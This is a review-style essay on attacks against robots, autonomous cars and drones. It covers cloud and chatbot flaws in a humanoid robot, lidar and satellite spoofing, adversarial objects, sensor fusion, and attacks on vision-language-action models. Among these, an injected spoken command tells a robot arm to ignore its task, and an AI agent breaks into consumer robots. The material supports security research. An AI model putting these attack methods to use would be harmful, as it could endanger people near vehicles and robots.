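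Vulnerability lists can also include sensor weaknesses. In 2017 the US government published an alert about accelerometers that sound can disturb, and VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes perception and actuation logic among the subjects for which the company will issue records. More sensor weaknesses may therefore appear in such lists.

Academic papers are biased in the other direction. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 attacks on machines controlled by large AI models by where the attacker first gets in. Perception and the interfaces that turn a model's output into actions had the most attacks, while networks and the software connecting a robot's parts had few. This partly reflects what Liu and colleagues were looking for, since 50 of the 58 attacks directly involve the AI model. They warn that such counts measure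 how much attention researchers pay to an attack, not how likely it is. The same is true of the database, so differences between the two reflect what hackers and academics choose to study more than which attacks are likely.

### From the chatbot to the legs

People who blame complexity can accept all of these cases and still count them as evidence for their view. A missing password explains how an intruder got in, but not why access to an entertainment unit or a chatbot gives control of a vehicle's brakes or a robot's legs.

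Physical harm was possible in the car that Koscher and colleagues tested because of how its parts were connected. Most of the car's computers acted on any correctly formatted message, whatever its source. Some accepted a command to stop communicating while the car was moving, although the relevant standard required them to reject it. The car had separate networks for its more and less critical parts, but the unit that handled phone calls was connected to both, and the researchers reprogrammed it from the less critical side.

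The G1's second flaw is a modern version of this. Users can upload documents to the robot's chatbot, but the upload function didn't properly check where it saved them. An intruder could place a file in a folder that another program trusted, which would then run the file with full administrator rights. The robot's internal messaging also accepted control messages without a login, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). The chatbot has nothing to do with walking, but these connections made it a way into the computer that controls the legs.

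Some of the failures also arose from how parts worked together. Unitree's encryption worked, and the Bluetooth software could safely hand out an encrypted key as long as the cloud service decrypted it only for the owner. Checkoway and colleagues found a similar problem in the car they studied, where nearly all the flaws were at boundaries between code from different organisations. For example, the software for the built-in phone could deliver messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but another company's code that received them was written for messages of no more than about 100 bytes. Either piece of code might have passed inspection on its own.

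The two explanations can be put into one formula. If a machine has *n* functions that an outsider can reach, and each has an exploitable flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one way in is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In an invented example, a machine has 20 functions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw, so the chance that at least one is flawed is 64 per cent. Better security practice that cut the chance per function to 1 per cent would reduce the overall chance to 18 per cent. Cutting the functions to 4 without improving the practice would give nearly the same result, 19 per cent. The number of ways into a machine depends on both how many functions it has and how well they are secured, so neither side can settle the argument by citing that number.

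Better security is usually easier to sell than a robot with a fifth of the functions. Unitree blocked Laflamme's attack by adding one check, and customers kept their chatbot. Yarbo's shared password would have been just as bad on a mower with half the parts. The evidence that complexity matters is stronger for what happens after a break-in. Boeing's rebuilt helicopter kept flying safely with hackers in its camera software because its designers had kept the camera but cut the connections the intruders needed.

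### When AI finds the flaws

IOActive (2026) argues that breaking into a robot no longer requires someone who understands robot software, electronics and control. The company contributed to a study by Alias Robotics, which built an AI agent equipped with information on robot protocols and hacking methods. In tests, the agent broke into a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot.

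A person can gain access to other people's machines without intending to break in. In early 2026, the owner of a DJI robot vacuum wanted to drive it with a video game controller, and used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's cloud service. The service also accepted his login for other people's vacuums, which gave him access to about 7,000 of them in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Schneier, who had called complexity the worst enemy of security, wrote about the case in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026): "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that." The IoT, or "internet of things", is the name for everyday objects with a network connection.

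Missing ownership checks are hard to find with older automated tools. Fuzzing, for example, usually relies on a crash to reveal a bug, but a cloud service doesn't crash when it carries out the wrong customer's commands. AI can find such mistakes by reading the code and comparing what it does with what it should do. In results that Anthropic published in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs of this general kind when given only the code, and they found new ones in operating systems and a security chip design. None of this was robot software, but robots also use operating systems and chips.

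Makers can use the same tools, and they have the source code, which attackers usually have to reconstruct. They can search it for flaws before the product goes on sale. They can also fix a cloud service for every customer at once, as SharkNinja did.

Changes to the robot itself are slower, because someone has to test that it still walks or brakes properly and owners have to install the update. Suppose that an AI tool finds 50 flaws in a week and the maker's engineers can fix and test 5 a week. The last fix will arrive ten weeks later, and until then an attacker with the same tool needs only one flaw that is still open. A company that can't keep up, or that has gone out of business, leaves its robots exposed to people who previously lacked the skill to attack them. Easier flaw finding therefore seems likely to help attackers more than makers for robots already in use, but could help makers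 more for new ones. If makers do remove most of the ordinary flaws, sensor attacks will matter relatively more, because makers can't learn how to stop a laser by reading code.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which the European Union, Japan and many other countries apply to new cars, vans, lorries and buses, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing cybersecurity. They must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers' parts, test their protections, watch for attacks after the sale, and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite signals and interference with sensors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, including robot mowers and humanoids. Since September 2026, makers have had to give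 the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. From December 2027, they may not put a product on the EU market with known exploitable flaws, and will have to protect it against unauthorised access and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act exempts products made exclusively for defence, such as a robot dog built only for armies.

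## Does combining sensors stop attacks?

UN Regulation 155 covers interference with a car's sensors, but it doesn't say how many kinds of sensor a car should have. An added sensor can give attackers another way in, but it can also serve as a check on the others. Researchers have tested whether combining kinds of sensor makes a machine harder to attack than using only one, mostly on cars with cameras and lidar. The answer depends a lot on how the software combines the readings and on whether the attacker planned for that.

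### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, the software merges the sensors' data before identifying any objects. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a typical design, in which the software finds the camera pixel that each lidar point falls on and attaches that pixel's information to the point. A neural network then finds objects in the combined points.

In late fusion, the camera and the lidar each have their own detector, and the software compares the two finished lists of objects. A common test divides the area shared by the two detectors' boxes around an object by the total area the boxes cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 80 high, but one is 20 pixels further to the right. They share 6,400 pixels and cover 9,600, which gives a score of 0.67. If the threshold is 0.5, the software treats them as one object. Many newer systems use mid-level fusion, which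 processes each sensor's data part of the way and merges the intermediate results.

Early fusion relies on accurate calibration and timing. If the software has the camera's angle wrong by one degree, a lidar point 40 metres away is misplaced by about 70 centimetres. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded scene, BEVFusion, a widely used learned fusion system, missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Early fusion also relies on the network having learned how much weight to give each sensor, which engineers can't simply look up in its parameters.

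Late fusion relies on separate detectors and a rule for when only one of them reports an object. Engineers can read and change that rule. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives this ability as a reason why two leading open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, used fixed rules, although learned fusion may be more accurate.

### Attacks that fusion stops

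Combining sensors works well against attacks that don't take it into account. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added false lidar points in the pattern of a car to recorded street scenes and left the camera images unchanged. When the points were close in front of the vehicle, they often fooled detectors that used only lidar. They generally fooled three of the four detectors that combined lidar and camera data in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, because the camera images showed no car there. The fourth, EPNet, was fooled more often, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack. A badly designed detector may therefore lose much of the benefit of a second sensor.

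The same principle helps protect drones against sound that disturbs their motion sensors. Zhang and colleagues note that flight controllers such as Pixhawk carry several of these sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect the others.

Researchers have rarely checked whether fusion would stop the attacks they publish. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 4 had been tested against fused sensors. Khan, Hasan and Tariqul Islam found a similar gap in *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), where only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked fused perception. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers covering robots as well as cars, also lists the fragility of fusion as an overlooked problem.

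The other 55 of the 59 attacks might still work against a robotaxi, but their published success rates are little evidence of how well. The few attacks that researchers tested on fused systems aren't a representative sample, since several were designed to defeat fusion and failed attempts are harder to publish.

### A false distance behind a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that takes the camera into account. A single camera measures direction well but can't measure distance directly, so a small car nearby and a larger one further away can produce the same image. The attacker therefore places the false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight to it. The camera shows a car in that direction, but its image can't establish which distance is right. Similarly, the delivery robot's ten speed sensors couldn't establish which of its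 two disputed position sensors was right.

In one of their examples, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 lidar points. They added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, and a fused detector reported the car at the false position instead of the real one. The matching test described above might not prevent this. At 32 metres a car looks 25/32 as wide and as high as at 25 metres, so its box has about 61 per cent of the area. If the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the score is about 0.61, which still counts as a match.

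Researchers simulated more than 75 million attack variations on seven detectors, four of which combined data from different sensors, using up to 200 false points. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one variation produced a false car. The success rate on the road could be lower, because an attacker there can't try thousands of variations and keep the best. Hiding the real car was harder, but at 35 metres, false points placed at a well-chosen distance hid about half of the cars from every detector except EPNet.

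They tested an eighth system, Apollo, in a driving simulator, where a series of false positions also misled its tracking and control. In a test with a real lidar and laser, they placed false points at chosen distances behind a car, but they didn't fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving.

A sensor that measures distance by other means, such as radar, could provide the missing check, but the tests covered only cameras and lidar. Lidars have also improved since then. Zhang and colleagues describe newer models that vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, though researchers have attacked some of these too.

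### One object that defeats several sensors

A single printed object can mislead both a camera detector and a lidar detector, because its shape affects the pixels in the camera image and the pattern of lidar echoes. Cao and colleagues used such an object to challenge the assumption, made by supporters of fusion, that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. They started from models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and had a computer adjust the surface until neither detector reported the object. The adjustments averaged about 3.4 centimetres.

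The researchers tested three objects on combinations of detectors from Apollo and other software, digitally inserting each object into 100 recorded scenes. Both detectors missed the objects in 91 to 100 per cent of scenes. Since neither detector reported anything in those scenes, no rule for combining their results could have helped. Random dents of about the same size worked in only 8 per cent of scenes, so the success came from the computer's search for a shape, not from denting alone.

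The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real car detected a printed 75-centimetre cube in only 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. Cao and colleagues no longer had access to the car when they tested the camera and lidar together, so they used a miniature road. Neither sensor detected a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none. They didn't test learned fusion, radar or a complete self-driving car on a road.

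The attack assumed full knowledge of the detectors, which an outsider might not have. But objects designed for one combination of detectors also fooled other combinations about 75 per cent of the time. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) needs even less inside knowledge because it designs objects using only the detectors' confidence scores. These objects worked on both camera-only and camera-lidar systems.

Adding radar to cameras and lidar doesn't necessarily stop attacks. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used two small objects to continuously hide a car from a real test vehicle equipped with all three kinds of sensor. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, explains that each object has a smooth metal surface to deflect radar, a coloured patch to mislead the camera, and reflective properties that interfere with lidar.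 This is probably the strongest evidence against relying on sensors that work on different physical principles, because the test used real hardware and all three kinds of sensor. However, it involved only one test vehicle, and an attacker presumably has to place the objects on or near the car they want to hide.

Khan and Hasan instead created an object that wasn't there. They added an image of a car or pedestrian to recorded camera data, and matching points to the lidar data, in 400 scenes. The detector detected the false object in 342 of them, or 85.5 per cent. An attacker on the road would have to project the image and inject the lidar points in the right place, within about a tenth of a second of each other, while the target car was moving. Khan and Hasan simulated only the effect this would have on the sensor data.

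Khan and Hasan's experiment may not have tested fusion at all. The detector they used, PointPillars, normally works on lidar points, and Hallyburton and colleagues class it as lidar-only. Khan and Hasan describe a version that also receives camera data, but they don't report how often it accepted the false points without the matching image. If it did so in 80 per cent of scenes, the camera attack added very little. They also copied the objects from other scenes, so the detector may have recognised a realistic car about as often as it recognises real ones.

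### Satellite spoofing at the right moment

A robotaxi also uses fusion to work out its own position. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) attacked Apollo's positioning software, which combined satellite positions, motion sensors and lidar matched to a map. Many people expected this combination to defeat satellite spoofing, and it usually did. Even when Shen and colleagues worked out the most effective false signal, 71 per cent of their attacks moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres. The estimate would have had to move over 90 centimetres to run the car off the road, and 2.4 metres to put it in the opposite lane.

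In the remaining cases the estimate sometimes moved by more than 2 metres, and the reason lies in how the software weighs its inputs. Apollo used a Kalman filter, which predicts the position from the motion sensors and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. In one dimension, that part is

*P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the square of the typical error in the filter's own estimate and *R* is the same for the measurement. A filter that is unsure of its own estimate therefore follows the measurement closely. To protect itself against bad data, the software discards a measurement if the square of its distance from the prediction, divided by *P* + *R*, exceeds 3.841. Correct measurements fail this test about one time in twenty.

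The table shows what happens when an attacker sends the largest false satellite offset that passes the test, followed by a correct lidar measurement. The figures are invented, with a typical error of 10 centimetres for both measurements.

| | Filter's own error 10 cm | Filter's own error 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest false offset that passes | 28 cm | 62 cm |
| Resulting shift in the estimate | 14 cm | 56 cm |
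| Largest lidar difference that then passes | 24 cm | 27 cm |
| Correct lidar measurement | accepted | discarded |

In the first case, the lidar pulls the estimate back towards the true position. In the second, the filter's estimate has just moved most of the way to the false position and its estimated uncertainty has fallen, so the filter treats the correct lidar measurement as the bad data. The attacker can then increase the false offset without the lidar pulling the estimate back. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. The pilots described a similar problem when they warned that false satellite data can override more robust sensors.

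An attacker can't choose when the filter's estimates will be uncertain, since that depends on sensor noise and software errors. In Shen and colleagues' attack, someone follows the target car, waits for a period of uncertainty and then rapidly increases the false offset. They calculated the attack's effects from six recordings of real drives and didn't try it on a moving car. With two minutes for each attack and the best settings, it would have put the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and in the wrong lane in at least 91.3 per cent. With settings that an attacker could find in advance, the averages were 84 and 81 per cent.

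These results and the 71 per cent come from the same software, and they differ mainly because the attacks were timed differently. A test that sends false signals at random moments would make this system seem much safer than it is against an attacker who can wait for the right moment.

The attack is specific to filters that weigh and discard measurements in this way, but 14 of the 18 designs Shen and colleagues found in leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used some kind of Kalman filter. A newer system might avoid the problem by giving satellite measurements little weight wherever it has a good map.

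### When one sensor does most of the work

A system may have two kinds of sensor but rely almost entirely on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in five systems that combine cameras with radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They disturbed one sensor's data at a time in recorded drives, for example by blurring the camera image or adding and removing radar points.

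Strong vertical blur reduced the detection score of CRN, one of the object detectors, by about 25 per cent and raised the average error of one of the distance estimators about fivefold. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered CRN's score by only about 3 per cent. Adding a few false radar points raised it slightly, which suggests that such small changes in the score don't mean much.

These systems do resist attacks on radar, but Zhou and colleagues explain that this is largely because the radar has little influence. In typical object detectors of this kind, the software first uses the camera image to estimate where objects might be, then keeps only the radar points that match those locations. It therefore discards a false radar echo, but also a correct echo from a car that the camera has missed. The radar can improve the estimated distance to an object the camera has detected, but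 counting it as an independent check would overstate the car's protection.

Camera-lidar systems can have the same weakness. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a printed patch on a vehicle that made fused detectors miss the vehicle. The attack worked through the camera alone, even though lidar usually contributes more to locating objects in three dimensions.

Blurring camera images destroys information that radar can't replace, such as the colour of a traffic light, so even a well-designed camera-radar system would lose some accuracy. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the fused systems with camera-only versions, so their results show which sensor matters more but not how much protection radar adds.

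### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for driving. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make cars less safe because their readings can conflict with the cameras', leaving it unclear which to trust.

Tesla based this on practical experience. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said at a 2021 conference that the company's radar couldn't measure height well, so a bridge over the road could look like a stationary vehicle in the lane. The software sometimes combined this reading with something in the camera image and slowed the car for no reason. Karpathy later added that every extra sensor has to be bought, calibrated and maintained, and takes engineers' time away from improving the cameras. These drawbacks are real, and the experiments with EPNet and with delayed lidar data support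 the claim that poor fusion can cause errors.

But the situations that make sensors disagree still occur after one sensor is removed. If the camera misses a pedestrian whom a radar would have detected, a camera-only car gets no conflicting reading and may hit the pedestrian. Musk's question also has reasonable answers, such as slowing down until the readings agree or weighting each sensor by its precision in the current conditions, though none is right every time. Newer radars that measure height also address the bridge problem more directly than removing the radar does.

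Against attacks, neither company's approach is as clearly better as its supporters suggest. A camera-only car is immune to lidar and radar spoofing, including the false distances that Hallyburton and colleagues produced, but it is more exposed to attacks on cameras. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, printed patches that hide an object from the camera cause a collision only if the car has no other kind of sensor to detect it. The patch in *Fusion is Not Enough* is an exception, so a second sensor isn't enough if the software doesn't use it well.

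Both sides often cite accidents instead. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Radar or lidar might have helped in these conditions.

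Extra sensors haven't prevented all of Waymo's accidents. The company recalled 672 cars in 2024 after one hit a telephone pole because its software had underestimated the damage this would cause. In 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars to correct software that had let some of them hit gates and chains.

The sensors' effect is hard to judge from such records because Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and operate only in chosen areas, while most drivers who use Tesla's system are supposed to supervise it and can prevent a crash. The two companies' software also differs. A fair comparison would need the same car and similar software with and without lidar.

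Even that would measure accidents, not attacks. Unlike fog or an ordinary traffic cone, an attack can be timed for a moment when a filter's position estimate is uncertain, or use an object whose shape a computer designed to escape two detectors. A car could drive 200 million miles safely because it resists attacks or because nobody attacked it. The accident record is good evidence about glare and rain, but it provides almost no evidence about whether lidar makes a car more secure.

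### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would use one car on a closed track and change only its sensors. Researchers would compare cameras alone, cameras with radar, cameras with lidar, and all three. They would have to train the software separately for each set, because switching off the lidar in a system trained to use it would understate how well cameras alone can perform. They should also test both early and late fusion for each set with more than one kind of sensor.

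Separate teams would then attack every version with the same money, time and knowledge. They would use some attacks fixed in advance, such as a standard false lidar object, to show what fusion stops when the attacker doesn't adapt. For the rest, they would be free to adapt to each version and wait for a moment when it is vulnerable, because the experiments so far suggest that this makes the largest difference. The researchers would count collisions and dangerous braking as well as missed objects. They would also drive every version without attacks, since a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree could resist attacks well and still be useless.

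To reliably distinguish an attack that works 10 per cent of the time from one that works 5 per cent of the time, the researchers would need about 435 driving runs for each version. With seven versions (cameras alone, and two for each of the other three sets), that makes 3,045 runs for a single attack. They could use recorded data to choose which attacks to test on the track. *ATLAS* (2026) already provides a large collection of simulated lidar attacks on real driving sequences and includes camera-lidar detectors, but it covers attacks on only one kind of sensor.

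If the adaptive teams needed far more time and money to defeat three kinds of sensor than one, the case for more sensors would be strong. If, with the same budget, they succeeded about as often against all three as against cameras alone, the extra sensors would be worth having for bad weather but not for security. If they succeeded more often against the car with all three, that would support the view that each sensor gives attackers another way to attack, at least for that car.

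## Does a false sensor reading reach the motors?

Most of the fusion experiments ended with a false or missing entry in the software's list of objects. That error causes harm only if it passes through tracking, prediction, planning and control and produces a wrong command to the brakes or motors. Each stage can shrink or enlarge the error. If four stages in a row each halved it, a sixteenth would remain, but if each increased it by 50%, it would grow to about five times its original size. Real stages don't scale errors this regularly, and the same stage can remove one kind of error and enlarge another.

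### Tracing an error through the car

Zhang and colleagues looked for an answer in the 121 papers they reviewed. For each attack, they drew a graph with three kinds of node: the attack on a sensor, the errors it causes in the software, and the physical result, such as a collision. An arrow from one node to another means the first can cause the second if a stated condition holds, such as the lidar outweighing the camera in the fused result.

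The nodes also have attributes that help determine whether an error gets any further. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error. Continuity is how well the error lasts from one frame (a complete set of readings from a sensor) to the next. It is low if the attack works in a single frame and high if it works in every frame. Distance is how far from the vehicle the error appears, and it counts as close only if the vehicle would have to react at once. An error normally passes its attributes on to the next one, but some stages change them.

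In the main example, a laser makes a lidar report a car that isn't there. The graph has two paths from this ghost car to the brakes. On the direct path, the ghost appears just in front of the vehicle and the planner brakes hard. But faking a car within 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult, because a close object normally produces a dense pattern of points and a laser can add only a limited number over a narrow angle. A ghost further away is easier to produce but doesn't require hard braking.

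In the second path, a distant ghost can affect the planner because it appears to move. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the ghost is 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, drifting towards the vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second. Nothing is in the way yet, but the prediction stage extends both movements and calculates that the vehicle and the ghost will be in the same place in three seconds. The planner may then brake for a collision that exists only in the prediction.

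An attack on the prediction stage needs high continuity, meaning that the false object must persist from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames. Tracking can compensate for the missed frames, because a tracker keeps an object on its list through short gaps. Engineers added that feature to handle sensors that occasionally miss a real car, but it works equally well for an attacker who misses a few frames.

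The graphs organise expert judgement and don't calculate how likely an attack is to succeed. Two researchers independently drew each graph, then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent of them rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues think existing equipment could produce the moving ghost, though they didn't include it in their experiments.

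### Errors that die out

An error that lasts only a moment rarely reaches the motors. To hide a pedestrian from a car, an attacker has to defeat the tracker as well as the detector. Suppose the tracker drops a pedestrian only after ten frames in a row without a detection, and the attack works in 90 per cent of frames, independently. The chance that it works in all of a given ten frames is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If it works in half of all frames, the chance is about one in a thousand. Real successes probably come in clusters because neighbouring frames are so similar, which would help the attacker. Even so, an attack that succeeds in many individual frames may be almost harmless to a car that tracks objects. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack on predictions in which sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

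Sensor errors also become harder to produce as an object gets closer to the vehicle. At half the distance, the object fills about four times as many pixels and returns about four times as many lidar points, so the attacker has more to falsify. Researchers have hidden an object from a lidar at 5 metres, but the attack became less effective at shorter range. But a car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 5 metres only from about 28 kilometres an hour or less, so at higher speeds the object may reappear too late for the car to stop.

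Complete driving systems ignore some errors that simplified research versions would let through. Apollo, for example, uses its learned prediction network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise the layout of the lanes largely determines the prediction. Apollo also smooths an object's track before predicting its path, and may make no prediction if the object is moving too slowly. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car misled a prediction network and caused hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo wouldn't have predicted a path for a parked car.

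I don't consider rules like these defences, because Apollo's code is public and an attacker who has read it can wait for a road without lane markings. But because of these rules, an experiment on three research programs joined together may overstate the danger to a real car. The danger also depends on the scene. For example, a delay in detecting another vehicle causes a collision only if the two are approaching each other fast enough.

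### Errors that grow

Trackers can enlarge an error because many of them use an object's type to decide whether two detections are of the same object. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a drive from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving data, by changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker deleted the car's history and started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. The new track was too short for the prediction program to use, so it made no prediction for the car, even though the detector had reported an object there throughout. Changing the label might be easier for an attacker than hiding the car completely, since it takes less precision.

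A false position affects more of the system, because detection, prediction and planning all use the vehicle's estimate of where it is. Suppose that estimate drifts 50 centimetres to one side in half a second while the vehicle drives straight. The software locates other objects from this estimate, so a parked car appears to move sideways at 1 metre per second. When the software predicts three seconds ahead, it places the parked car 3 metres further over, which may be in the vehicle's path. The satellite attack on Apollo had to shift the estimate by over 90 centimetres to run the car off the road, but a smaller shift might be enough to make a car brake for no reason.

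Zhang and colleagues also tested this by changing the recorded vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre. In the case they describe, the prediction program then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the recorded one, even though the detector and tracker had made no mistakes.

Both tests used recorded data, and the researchers made the changes directly in the software. The tests show that these stages can enlarge an error, but not how often this happens or whether someone with a laser or a radio transmitter could cause the kind of error that gets enlarged.

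I think the form of the error matters more than the number of stages. Smoothing and tracking work well against errors that jump about from frame to frame, as many accidental errors do. An error that persists and changes steadily resembles real movement, which the software has good reason to act on. The later stages therefore help an attacker who can produce such an error, but hinder one who can't.

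### Drones and their filters

Developers of drone software have tended to trust their filters and backup sensors. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (2024), reported known sensor attacks to the developers of three open-source autopilots, PX4, ArduPilot and Paparazzi. Some replied that current hardware and well-tuned filters would stop the attacks. Others considered sensor attacks a problem for hardware designers.

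The researchers examined six kinds of attack. An attacker can imitate satellite signals, jam them, direct sound at the motion sensors, disturb the compass with a magnetic field, interfere with the wiring that carries sensor data, or project images on the ground to confuse a downward-facing camera. The researchers considered each attack as earlier work had demonstrated it and in a worst case, usually one in which the attacker controls every sensor of that kind at once. Nobody had demonstrated the worst cases on real vehicles.

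At first the researchers could reproduce only 6 of these 12 attacks. Their GPS spoofing failed because the drone's receiver also used other satellite systems and its motion sensors contradicted the false signal. It succeeded once they fitted a receiver that used only GPS and changed the software to give satellite data more weight. They eventually reproduced 11 of the 12 by working out the conditions for each attack and adjusting its strength and timing.

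They sorted the conditions into seven kinds: the type of vehicle, its sensors, the autopilot program, the program's version, the flight mode, the settings and the surroundings. To find which ones mattered, they recorded false readings from real attacks and replayed them in a simulator. They lacked the equipment for the attack on the wiring, so they estimated those readings from another team's video. They ran each flight with and without the attack to separate its effects from those of other causes, such as wind. The type of vehicle alone could decide the result. Sound that made a drone crash had no effect on a ground rover, which doesn't need to know how far it is tilting. The results of a further 33 attacks on real equipment matched the simulations.

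Kim and colleagues then checked how often real vehicles met the conditions, using 30,059 logs that owners had put online. The table gives the share of logs in which the vehicle met them.

| | ArduPilot, crash | ArduPilot, failed mission | PX4, crash | PX4, failed mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker doesn't know the set-up | 21% | 30% | 26% | 47% |
| Attacker knows it and picks the best attack | 75% | 75% | 77% | 100% |

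Their headline figure, that 57 per cent of users are vulnerable on average, matches the plain average of the eight figures in the table and four more for unstable flight. If they calculated it that way, it gives equal weight to attackers who know everything about a drone's set-up and attackers who know nothing. It also gives the 101 ArduPilot logs the same weight as the 29,958 from PX4. The second row of the table also includes the worst-case attacks, which may not yet be possible.

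The results for demonstrated attacks are more favourable to the developers. Five of the six could not have crashed any of the logged ArduPilot vehicles. The demonstrated sound attack crashed only vehicles with a single set of motion sensors and an old version of the program. When the researchers falsified the readings from one or two of a drone's three gyroscopes, the drone tilted by about 20 degrees and then recovered, because the software switched to a gyroscope that still worked. The sixth attack, interference with the wiring, can corrupt every sensor connected to it. The conditions for it to cause a crash were present in 64 per cent of the ArduPilot logs, though this was the one attack that the team could only simulate.

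When an attack got through, ArduPilot's own safety responses sometimes caused the crash. In one test, false readings from all the motion sensors triggered the software's response to vibration. It switched to a simpler way of estimating the drone's movement, which tolerates vibration but is less accurate, and the drone crashed. With this response turned off, the drone flew steadily for about 50 seconds longer, until the software detected a mismatch between the motion sensors and the satellite data. It treated the satellite data as faulty and stopped using it, and the drone crashed again. With that response off too, the software treated the compass as faulty instead and turned the drone sharply towards a false heading, and it crashed again. The drone stayed fairly stable only when Kim and colleagues turned off all three responses and made ArduPilot switch to a manual flight mode.

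Each of these responses is sensible for natural faults, since satellite signals and compasses are disturbed more often than motion sensors. Perrow's warning that safety devices bring new interactions fits this case better than most. PX4, by contrast, reacted too late in the sound attack, switching to another sensor only after the drone had hit the ground. The proposed remedy, manual mode, helps only if a pilot is ready to take over.

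The logs may not represent drones in general, because one owner can upload many flights and people who share logs may fly more experimental machines than most. Kim and colleagues also left out the price and availability of the attacker's equipment, so a vehicle that meets every condition may still be too expensive to attack.

### One network between camera and motor

Zhang and colleagues left out designs in which one network replaces most of the stages, so we can't learn much from their graph about vision-language-action models. These models have no separate tracker or prediction stage that could enlarge an error or discard a false detection lasting a single frame. Errors can still grow around the control loop because a wrong movement changes what the camera records next, as Liu and colleagues point out.

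In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested physical attacks on the sensors of four such models, in a simulator and on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. Six attacks disturbed the cameras, for example by blinding them with a laser or disrupting their image stabilisation with ultrasound. The other two drowned out the user's spoken instruction or added a false one. Without an attack, the four models together completed 33 of 40 attempts to pick up a block and put it in the right place. Under the six camera attacks, they completed 12 of 240. Some failures were harmless, but in others the arm dropped objects or hit things around it.

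The simulated and real results differ a lot for some models, although Lu and colleagues describe them as closely aligned. When the researchers projected a strong pattern into the scene, π0, an openly available model, completed 77 to 98 per cent of tasks in the simulator, depending on the task set, but only 1 of 10 attempts on a real arm. When interference cut and misplaced parts of the image, π0 completed 45 to 95 per cent of tasks in the simulator and none of 10 attempts on the real arm. The real task used different training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but a good score in this simulator is weak evidence that a robot will resist the same attack.

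The false spoken instruction told the robot to ignore its task and stay still. The real arm still completed the task in 9 of 10 attempts with π0, and in none with a model designed to follow instructions more closely. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 may have memorised which movements go with which scene. If so, π0 resisted the attack because the instruction had little influence on it, which is much the same reason the camera-radar systems resisted false radar echoes.

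Training on disturbed images helped. Under medium-strength blur in the simulator, the weakest model, OpenVLA, had completed almost no tasks. After the extra training, it completed 8 per cent of the long tasks and 46 to 67 per cent of the others. The training lowered performance on undisturbed images by about 3 per cent across the models. But this protection may not extend to other inputs. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested 17 kinds of disturbance in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* and found that models hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds. Disturbances to the actions did the most damage, perhaps because no later stage of the model can correct them.

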